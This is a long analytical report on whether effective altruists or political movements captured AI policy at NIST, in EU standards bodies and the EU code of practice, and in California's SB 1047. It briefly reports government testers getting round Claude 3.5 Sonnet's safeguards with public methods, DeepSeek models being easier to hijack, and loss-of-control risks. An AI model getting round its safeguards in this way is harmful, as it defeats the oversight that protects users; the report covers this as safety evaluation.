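The purpose of the grants is partly on the record. Open Philanthropy openly paid to train people for policy work and to place them. The official who recommended the $2.5 million Good Ventures gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Open Philanthropy deliberately sought to get its kind of expert into government, but no published letter or grant shows it planning a particular clause in the way that Breen and Quigley planned the enforcement of the Production Code.

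Section 4 of the Biden order is the critics' best example of the advisers' effect on policy, but security officials and earlier policies explain much of its text. The fellows in Congress are not credited with anything comparable. In Britain, the movement had real influence, helping to set the agenda of a summit and staff an institute, but it did not produce binding rules.

Harm to the public is even harder to find. The only binding duty on developers required a few very large companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, and it lasted about 15 months. To show that this duty harmed the public, a critic would need to identify a protection against present harms that officials dropped to make room for it. The closest example is the British institute's decision in 2025 not to work on bias, but ministers presented that as a shift towards national security, and it came well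 after the events Politico described.

The advisers may matter more than the order did. Everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an early and favourable assessment by a group that advises donors. A similar programme, TechCongress, has had a more modest effect on congressional staffing, with 35 of its 130 fellows becoming permanent staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Horizon now also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The previous year's participants went to employers including the Trump White House's science office and the Heritage Foundation, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). A critic could see a movement changing parties when the government changed, while Horizon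 would see proof that it has no party line. The list of employers fits both readings, and only a record of what the participants argued for in those jobs could show which is right.

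## The US standards agency and its AI institute, 2023 to 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency. It is part of the Commerce Department and cannot fine anyone or ban a product. Critics have accused two movements in turn of capturing its work on AI. In 2023 and 2024 they suspected effective altruists, because of a planned grant to RAND and the appointment of one researcher. Since 2025 they have suspected President Trump's political movement, which wants lighter AI regulation and no diversity policy in government. These charges are easier to check than those about congressional fellows because NIST publishes its guidance, often in several drafts that anyone can compare.

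### A voluntary framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists 72 recommended outcomes under four functions. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants would decide who is responsible for the system (govern), work out whom it could harm (map), test its error rates for different groups (measure), and then fix, restrict or switch it off (manage). NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk, and the bank can ignore any of the 72 outcomes.

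In 2025 Texas passed a law that gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. The law refers to the most recent version, so a company's legal position in Texas could change when NIST revises the guidance.

NIST drafted the framework in the open. According to NIST's online guide, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and more than 240 organisations contributed. NIST asked for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It held no ballot like ISO's, so its staff decided the final text, but outsiders can read the comments and see who asked for what.

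In January 2023, ten months before the AI Safety Institute existed, NIST advised developers to safely stop building and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present". This advice, which matters for the later accusations, is stronger than anything in the Biden order, though it is not binding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, had commented during the drafting, as had companies and civil rights groups. If the campaigners influenced the passage, they did so through ordinary advocacy.

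### The planned grant to RAND

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out the department's duties under Biden's executive order on AI. Members of Congress were criticizing the institute within weeks.

On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director. A statement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), lists the signatories, including the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they meant to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. They did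 not mention the plan at a public listening session two weeks later, or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

The lawmakers also complained that groups working on AI safety hid behind secrecy and failed to give evidence for their claims. They did not name the intended grantees, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one. The letter's footnotes cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

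The complaint about procedure is well supported, since a committee spokeswoman described the November briefing on the record. The claim that ideology was behind it is weaker. One of the anonymous sources worked on policy for a major technology company, which may have had its own views on who should test its products. The lawmakers' objections to unreviewed research and grants awarded without competition would also have applied to a think tank with no connection to effective altruism. The lawmakers also did not want to close the institute. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the letter, later planned a bill to establish it permanently in law.

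### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped pioneer training on human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable. He then founded a research group whose project for testing frontier models became a separate third-party evaluator. He had long-standing ties to effective altruism and took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously.

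In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute. Its two anonymous sources said Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was behind the choice, and one said officials had rushed it through. Staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to the effective altruism movement would damage the institute's objectivity.

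Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST was used to careful measurement and would now have to test for hypothetical dangers. But the Biden order had directed the agency to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and he thought Christiano was extremely qualified for that work.

Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety on 16 April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes an Ars Technica passage that includes the official defence, that the institute needed the country's best people and had chosen them. The Slashdot headline is wrong about his job, since Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, ran the institute.

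The announcement also named other senior staff, including Rob Reich and Mark Latonero (Phib, 2024, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Reich, a Stanford political theorist, had written a book criticising the power of big philanthropy, and Latonero had worked on technology and human rights. Someone trying to give a billionaire's foundation control of the institute would probably not have chosen Reich. Few, if any, of the threatened resignations seem to have happened.

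Christiano's appointment is still the best evidence that effective altruists had influence at NIST. It put someone who shared the movement's main worry in charge of deciding how the government would test for it. The appointment would count as capture only if it also changed what NIST wrote.

### What the institute published and tested

In July 2024 the institute published draft voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. They covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, which effective altruists care about, but also sexual images of children. The institute published a second draft in January 2025, after public comment.

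In the same month as the first draft, NIST finished a generative AI companion to the framework. It listed 12 risks, including help with making weapons, harmful bias, environmental damage and false information. The document does not show that the institute's new staff were diverting NIST from present harms.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for their abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known methods. They published the result but had no power to delay a release.

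The institute's priorities matched the movement's, but they also matched the Biden order's, and security officials had wanted much of the same work. Events after the 2024 election help to separate these explanations.

### From safety to standards and innovation

Kelly left in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the Biden order. Fortune (2025) reported fears that planned layoffs would end the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute survived, but in March Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST had removed requests for work on AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had given priority to reducing "ideological bias".

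In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he told the centre to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules.

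The testing work that critics had attributed to effective altruists largely survived under an administration with no sympathy for them, while the work on fairness did not. This is good evidence that the testing programme did not depend on the movement. In May, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee had urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role in countering the threat from Chinese AI (House China Committee, 2025). Their letter is a better guide to why the centre survived than the literature on longtermism.

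CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the new priorities. The centre found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than American ones. It also counted how often they repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party.

### The instruction to edit the framework

By then the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its main document, the framework. The instruction was in the AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan that January, giving his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write it. The order is reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The White House invited ideas for the plan from the public and received more than 10,000 comments.

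The 2023 text contains less of this than the instruction implies.

| Subject | What the 2023 framework contains |
| --- | --- |
| Misinformation | The word does not appear in the text. |
| Climate change | The phrase does not appear. One of the 72 outcomes is to assess the environmental impact of training and running models, and an appendix mentions the effect of computing on the planet. |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | One category asks organisations to give priority to these processes in their workforce. Two outcomes ask for demographically diverse teams, and an appendix lists diversity experts among the people who help design AI systems. |

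The companion for generative AI does discuss misinformation, so the White House may have meant the whole set of documents. A year later, in August 2026, NIST had not made the deletions, and its website still displayed the 2023 text with a notice that a revision was in progress. Articles that describe the references as removed are wrong, since the White House had only instructed NIST to remove them.

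Supporters of the instruction have a reasonable argument that, on DEI, a measurement agency had used a technical document to answer a political question on which Americans disagree, whether a company should pursue diversity in its workforce. They worry about the word "misinformation" because officials could use it to press companies to suppress lawful opinions. This concern would also explain why the administration saw no contradiction in measuring Chinese propaganda.

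Defenders of the old text say that diverse teams notice failures that others miss. NIST documented failures of this kind in 2019, when it found that many face recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. But NIST needed good test data to find this, and it could delete the passages on staffing and still recommend testing for bias.

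Deleting the sections on bias as well would be more serious and harder to justify legally. The 2020 act requires NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness that include fairness and bias, and to update the framework in collaboration with outside organisations. The White House can ask NIST to remove the word "equity", but an action plan cannot override these requirements, which only Congress can change.

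### The order against "woke AI"

On the same day as the plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under its two principles, language models that federal agencies buy should be truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the order among that year's achievements in AI, and HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes it as protection against ideological bias in government tools.

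The order is an unusually direct case of a worldview entering technical rules, because it names the worldview it opposes. It calls DEI one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies, and gives "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of DEI concepts. NIST told organisations in its 2023 framework to look for systemic and human-cognitive bias, and said that either can occur without intent to discriminate. A vendor could have trouble satisfying both documents if a contracting officer read the order broadly.

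The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025, and it was milder than the order's title suggested. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, but they do not have to ask for the model itself. They must also ask for a way for users to report bad answers. Under the order, if the government ends a contract because the vendor breached it, it can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

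A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and supporters of the order can cite a real failure. In early 2024 Google's image generator depicted historical figures, including German soldiers of the Second World War, as people of various races, and Google apologised. Critics argue that a rule cannot be neutral when its only named example of dogma comes from one side. They also worry that companies will adjust their models for everyone to avoid losing federal contracts. This is plausible because maintaining a separate model for one customer is expensive, but companies make such decisions privately, so they are hard to observe.

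NIST did not write any of this. The order is binding on agencies and their suppliers, while NIST's framework is voluntary, so an administration that wants to change how companies build AI can do more through federal contracts than by editing NIST's advice.

### The centre in 2026

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that NIST and CAISI had a very important role to play in AI standards (Government Executive, 2026). In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman then became acting head of CAISI as well as director of NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), a conventional background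 for the job that does not suggest an ideological movement influenced his appointment.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have applied the order unevenly.

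NIST's guide to attacks on machine-learning systems shows how the order affected a technical text. NIST published one edition in March 2025 and a draft of the next in November 2026. The draft's abstract, by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is almost word for word the old one, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The draft also drops the old edition's series label, "Trustworthy and Responsible AI", and adds technical material on attacks against AI agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December, so its usual procedure continues, although comments are unlikely to restore the old term.

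More seriously, the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

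Work continues elsewhere in NIST. In July the agency announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should make it harder for developers to train their models on the test data.

### Open procedure, appointment or order

The changes came by different routes, and the route says a good deal about who could have objected in time.

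| Change | Route | Effect on rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI framework, 2023 | Act of Congress, then open drafting | New voluntary guidance |
| Planned research grants, 2023 | Private plan, disclosed to committee staff | None known |
| Christiano's appointment, 2024 | Choice of the commerce secretary | None directly |
| Guidelines on misuse, 2024 to 2025 | Public drafts and comments | Voluntary draft guidance |
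| Renaming as CAISI, 2025 | Decision of the commerce secretary | New mission, same voluntary testing |
| Deletions from the framework, 2025 | White House plan | None by August 2026 |
| "Woke AI" order, 2025 | Executive order, then budget office guidance | Binding terms in federal contracts |
| "Super intelligence", 2026 | Executive order | New vocabulary |

Effective altruists had their clearest success through an appointment, while the Trump administration has relied mainly on orders and plans. Neither approach changed the published framework. An open procedure is slow, and anyone who wants to change what it produced has to repeat it or openly bypass it.

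### Elected governments and capture

Both administrations can defend their decisions by saying that they won an election. NIST's director and the commerce secretary answer to the president, whom voters can replace, unlike the board of a foundation. Raimondo was entitled to choose Christiano, and Trump was entitled to ask for different priorities. People who call the choice of Christiano capture because a politician imposed it on reluctant scientists should say the same of the change in priorities, which political advisers imposed on a document that 240 organisations had helped to write.

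Trump's side can fairly claim the clearer mandate. He had campaigned against diversity programmes and began closing the federal ones on his first day back in office, while few Biden voters in 2020 had heard of longtermism. But Biden's order publicly set out the work that Christiano was hired to do.

A movement can capture an agency through an elected government as well as by going around it. But if the president openly promised a policy and then carried it out, the simplest explanation is that the political system worked, even if the policy is bad. To establish capture, a critic would need to show that a narrower group obtained something voters had not been offered, or that the government interfered with the agency's findings as well as its priorities.

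On the evidence so far, the planned deletions would do the public little harm. They concern a few voluntary recommendations, which companies can keep following if they value them. A larger problem is that a framework becomes less useful to companies, and to foreign governments that want to align with it, if its contents change with each president.

The halt in publication could do more damage. People outside government paid for the tests and cannot repeat most of them, because they lack the centre's access to unreleased models. The halt may have an innocent explanation, such as the loss of staff, the lack of a permanent director or the sensitivity of the results. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. If officials were withholding results to protect a company or a political message, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than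 Christiano's beliefs or the deletion of the word "diversity".

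## European AI standards and the code of practice

NIST's framework is voluntary, but in the European Union a technical standard can determine how a company complies with the law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on two private standards bodies to work out the details. The details for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Critics mostly accuse large technology companies of dominating the standards. People linked to effective altruism were more visible in the work on the code, and one of them had publicly urged AI safety researchers to influence such rules.

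### How a private standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its working groups write a draft, the national standards bodies put it out for public comment, and CEN and CENELEC's members then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

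Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm that sells CV-screening software can use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. The European Commission stressed in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard has no such effect before citation and that Parliament and the member states can object to it afterwards.

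Harmonised standards used to deal with questions such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, which are harder to measure. For example, under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 76 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold. One of the 50 experts on AI standards whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* said that following a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. A committee that chooses a measure of bias therefore makes a legal and moral choice as well as a technical one.

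### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members for its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had described as members and a few from sources such as conference pages. The report gives figures for 143 people.

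| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The report's main finding was that corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, usually one from each. A few multinationals sent several people, including Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, which sent four each.

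The Commission has given two different answers about industry's share of the committee. Before the report came out, it accepted that industry had a majority and said that technical standards need industry's knowledge. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that, in a questionnaire the committee ran in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents had made up more than half of the experts.

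Both counts could be roughly right, because they may have classified consultants differently. The campaigners counted consultants with industry, since nobody knows who their clients are, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". Without the consultants, corporations make up only 38 per cent of the campaigners' sample. Neither source is complete. The Commission put the committee at more than 200 experts, and people who sell AI services have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public.

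*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* argues that corporate dominance of standard-setting bodies enables regulatory capture. It also says that corporate interests hold over half of the committee's seats, but this figure may come from the campaigners' count, since the paper names some of the same companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman noted that the EU's highest court had required public access to approved harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but suggested ways for the Commission to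 press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Eighty hours a week against five

The membership fee is a small part of what participation requires. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Most of the interviewees discussed international bodies such as ISO.

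European participants describe the same problem. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. EU law reserves places for four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU gives them grants, but they have no vote. The workers' organisation, the European Trade Union Confederation, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, only some of which concerns AI. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, it said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right had "limited teeth". To influence the votes, it would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies.

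A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry, and in Britain only two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but can still affect how others react to it. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

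But the less powerful groups have some authority in JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Roberts and Ziosi also heard that bringing in more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. Their interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards bodies, so the "Big Tech" in these accounts is mostly older companies with long experience of standards.

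### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute over the text of a standard concerned quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its products within the law. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the European committee's editor for quality management.

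The international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert said the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable. After more than a year of delay, JTC 21 wrote its own, EN 18286, going through the international text line by line and keeping what it could. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, a consumer organisation contributed from the start.

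The companies therefore lost the main argument over the first standard written for the Act, despite their numbers. They may have done better on the details, but outsiders can't check because the working drafts and minutes are confidential.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and members would skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. If they skipped the vote, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, wrote that working methods and participation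 rules had caused heated debates among the experts. Smith saw a tension between speed and broad consensus.

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Most of the other standards were still drafts that summer. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 35 JTC 21 standards and other documents under development in July, including those on risk management, bias, cybersecurity and human oversight.

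The EU had meanwhile amended the law to give high-risk AI systems more time to comply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that systems such as those that screen job applicants now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The draft amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026) cites the delayed standards as part of the background.

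The delay in the standards gave companies more time, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large firms had caused it on purpose. The committee's secretariat gave more ordinary reasons in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the subject is complex, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The suspicion is plausible, but no published document shows a plan to cause delay.

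### Thirteen experts with the pen

The rules for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could cover them. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, which companies could sign to show how they would comply. The Commission's AI Office opened the process in the summer of 2024. It received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

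The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from outside the AI companies, mainly for their expertise and independence, and divided them among four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. One of these dealt with assessing the risk, one with reducing it by technical means, and one with how companies should manage it internally. This division emphasized systemic risk before drafting began.

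Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent critic of big technology companies, chaired the group on internal management. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment.

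The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. Participants could comment on each draft, but only the companies that make general-purpose models could attend a separate set of workshops with the chairs. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that these companies would do most of the work on the code. They had better access than other participants, but the chairs wrote the text, and Google and Meta publicly criticised it.

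By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission began enforcing it in August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

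### What changed between the drafts

The code's treatment of systemic risk changed in ways that mattered to safety groups, companies and civil rights groups.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main list of systemic risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Same four as the third draft |
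| External evaluation | Independent experts assess risks where appropriate | Required before release unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Further considerations | Optional | Companies must consider them when looking for further risks |

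Of the changes, the requirement for external evaluation best matches what AI safety groups wanted. Many academics and civil society groups also wanted outside scrutiny, while companies had resisted it. The final code includes exemptions, though a company must look for an evaluator before it can say that none is available. These exemptions may reflect the companies' resistance or a shortage of people who can test such models.

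Loss of control, a central worry of the safety groups, appears in every version of the code. But the AI Act's preamble had already mentioned it, along with weapons and cyberattacks, before the chairs started work, so they could hardly have left it out.

The preamble also mentions discrimination and threats to democratic values, so the law does not explain why the chairs removed discrimination from the main list. Automated AI research also lost its separate place on the list. Companies wanted a shorter list, and their pressure explains both changes. A critic of effective altruism could add that the remaining risks are close to the movement's own priorities, which would make this another case of Baptists and bootleggers. But the influence of safety groups explains at most the removal of discrimination, because many safety researchers consider automated AI research one of the most dangerous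 uses of AI.

Civil society groups objected strongly to the third draft, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that the chairs could not make optional what the legislators had included. The final code partly met their objections by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights, the environment and democracy when they look for further risks, but it did not put discrimination back on the main list.

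The section on internal management, which came from the group where Anderljung was vice-chair, looks fairly conventional. Companies that follow it assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for checking that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. Risk managers with no interest in effective altruism could have written much the same text.

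### A public case for joining standards bodies

Anderljung had argued for this kind of work in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post with Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung. Governments often turn private standards into legal requirements, and the three feared that good methods for making very advanced AI safe would never become law unless somebody turned them into standards in time. They urged AI safety researchers to join standards bodies, serve on their committees and take part in the EU's work. If the existing bodies proved inadequate, they wanted people to consider creating a new one with leaders committed to safety.

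The post also lists the drawbacks of private standards, including the risk of capture by industry and weak democratic accountability. It warns that researchers' time is valuable and should not be spent lightly on committees. A commenter who had written an earlier report on the subject suggested giving priority to CEN and CENELEC, because their standards would support the AI Act. O'Keefe and Leung worked at OpenAI at the time, which makes it harder to separate the movement's influence from the companies', although all three authors wrote in a personal capacity.

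Some people acted on ideas like these, though they may not have read the post. SaferAI, a French non-profit, and the AI Standards Lab, a small group with roots in the AI safety community, have contributed to European standards work. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, two non-profits concerned with advanced AI, took part in the consultations on the code. Their participation is not evidence that any particular clause came from them.

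### Open advocacy and the four tests

The post meets the first test, because it states the aim and recommends ways to achieve it. It is also ordinary advocacy, since anyone could read the plan, and opponents could join the same committees or comment on the same drafts. Breen and Quigley, by contrast, hid their part in the campaign for a stricter Production Code. Openness would not excuse taking control of a committee, but the safety groups did not control JTC 21, and the AI Office chose the code's chairs.

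The case for capture is much weaker on the other tests. JTC 21 has so far produced one harmonised standard for the Act, on a subject of no special interest to effective altruists. The code adopted several things that safety groups wanted, but the Act, the companies' earlier promises and practice in other industries explain many of them. In May 2024, before the drafting began, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models.

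Whether the public lost depends mostly on the treatment of discrimination. People harmed by a biased model may have less protection because the code ranked that risk lower. However, the code covers only the models themselves, and the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems also apply to discrimination in hiring or credit. The delay to those rules may do more harm than the wording of the code. The duties on external evaluation and internal management seem to benefit the public, although they cost the companies money.

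Industry has a large numerical advantage in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's count does not identify people linked to effective altruism, but the 13 members it lists from civil society also include people from consumer groups and trade unions. Even if all 13 and all 23 members from academia and think tanks belonged to the movement, the 78 from corporations and consultancies would outnumber them by more than two to one. Numbers mattered less for the code, which 13 people drafted, including Anderljung. A movement looking for influence would have gained more from one vice-chair there than from several ordinary seats on JTC 21.

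People from the field have since gained other official positions. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was chair of the AI Act's Scientific Panel and Nicolas Moës was vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës has led The Future Society. The panel can alert the Commission to systemic risks, but the Commission decides how to respond. A separate advisory forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial views.

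## Frontier AI bills in the American states and Congress

In Europe, 13 appointed experts wrote the detailed rules for the most capable models. In the United States, state legislators have done much of this work. Their process is better documented because they publish each version of a bill and lobby groups declare their positions, so anyone can compare what a group wanted with what it got. AI safety groups, some of them linked to effective altruism, helped start the first major American bill on frontier models, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include some of its duties but omit several of the strictest.

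### SB 1047 and its sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces his interest partly to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco and partly to a woman the blogger knew, who had explained AI risk to Wiener. The blogger was sympathetic to the bill and relied on anonymous supporters for the account.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means that they help draft it and campaign for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors for the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Such lobbying arms do not have to name their donors publicly, so Open Philanthropy's support for the parent organisation is only a rough guide to who paid for the campaign.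 Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say on AI. Economic Security California Action is part of a progressive non-profit with no roots in effective altruism. It wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and the bill combined this with what the safety groups wanted.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to check who was buying enough computing power to train such a model. Developers would not have needed a state license to build one, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed.

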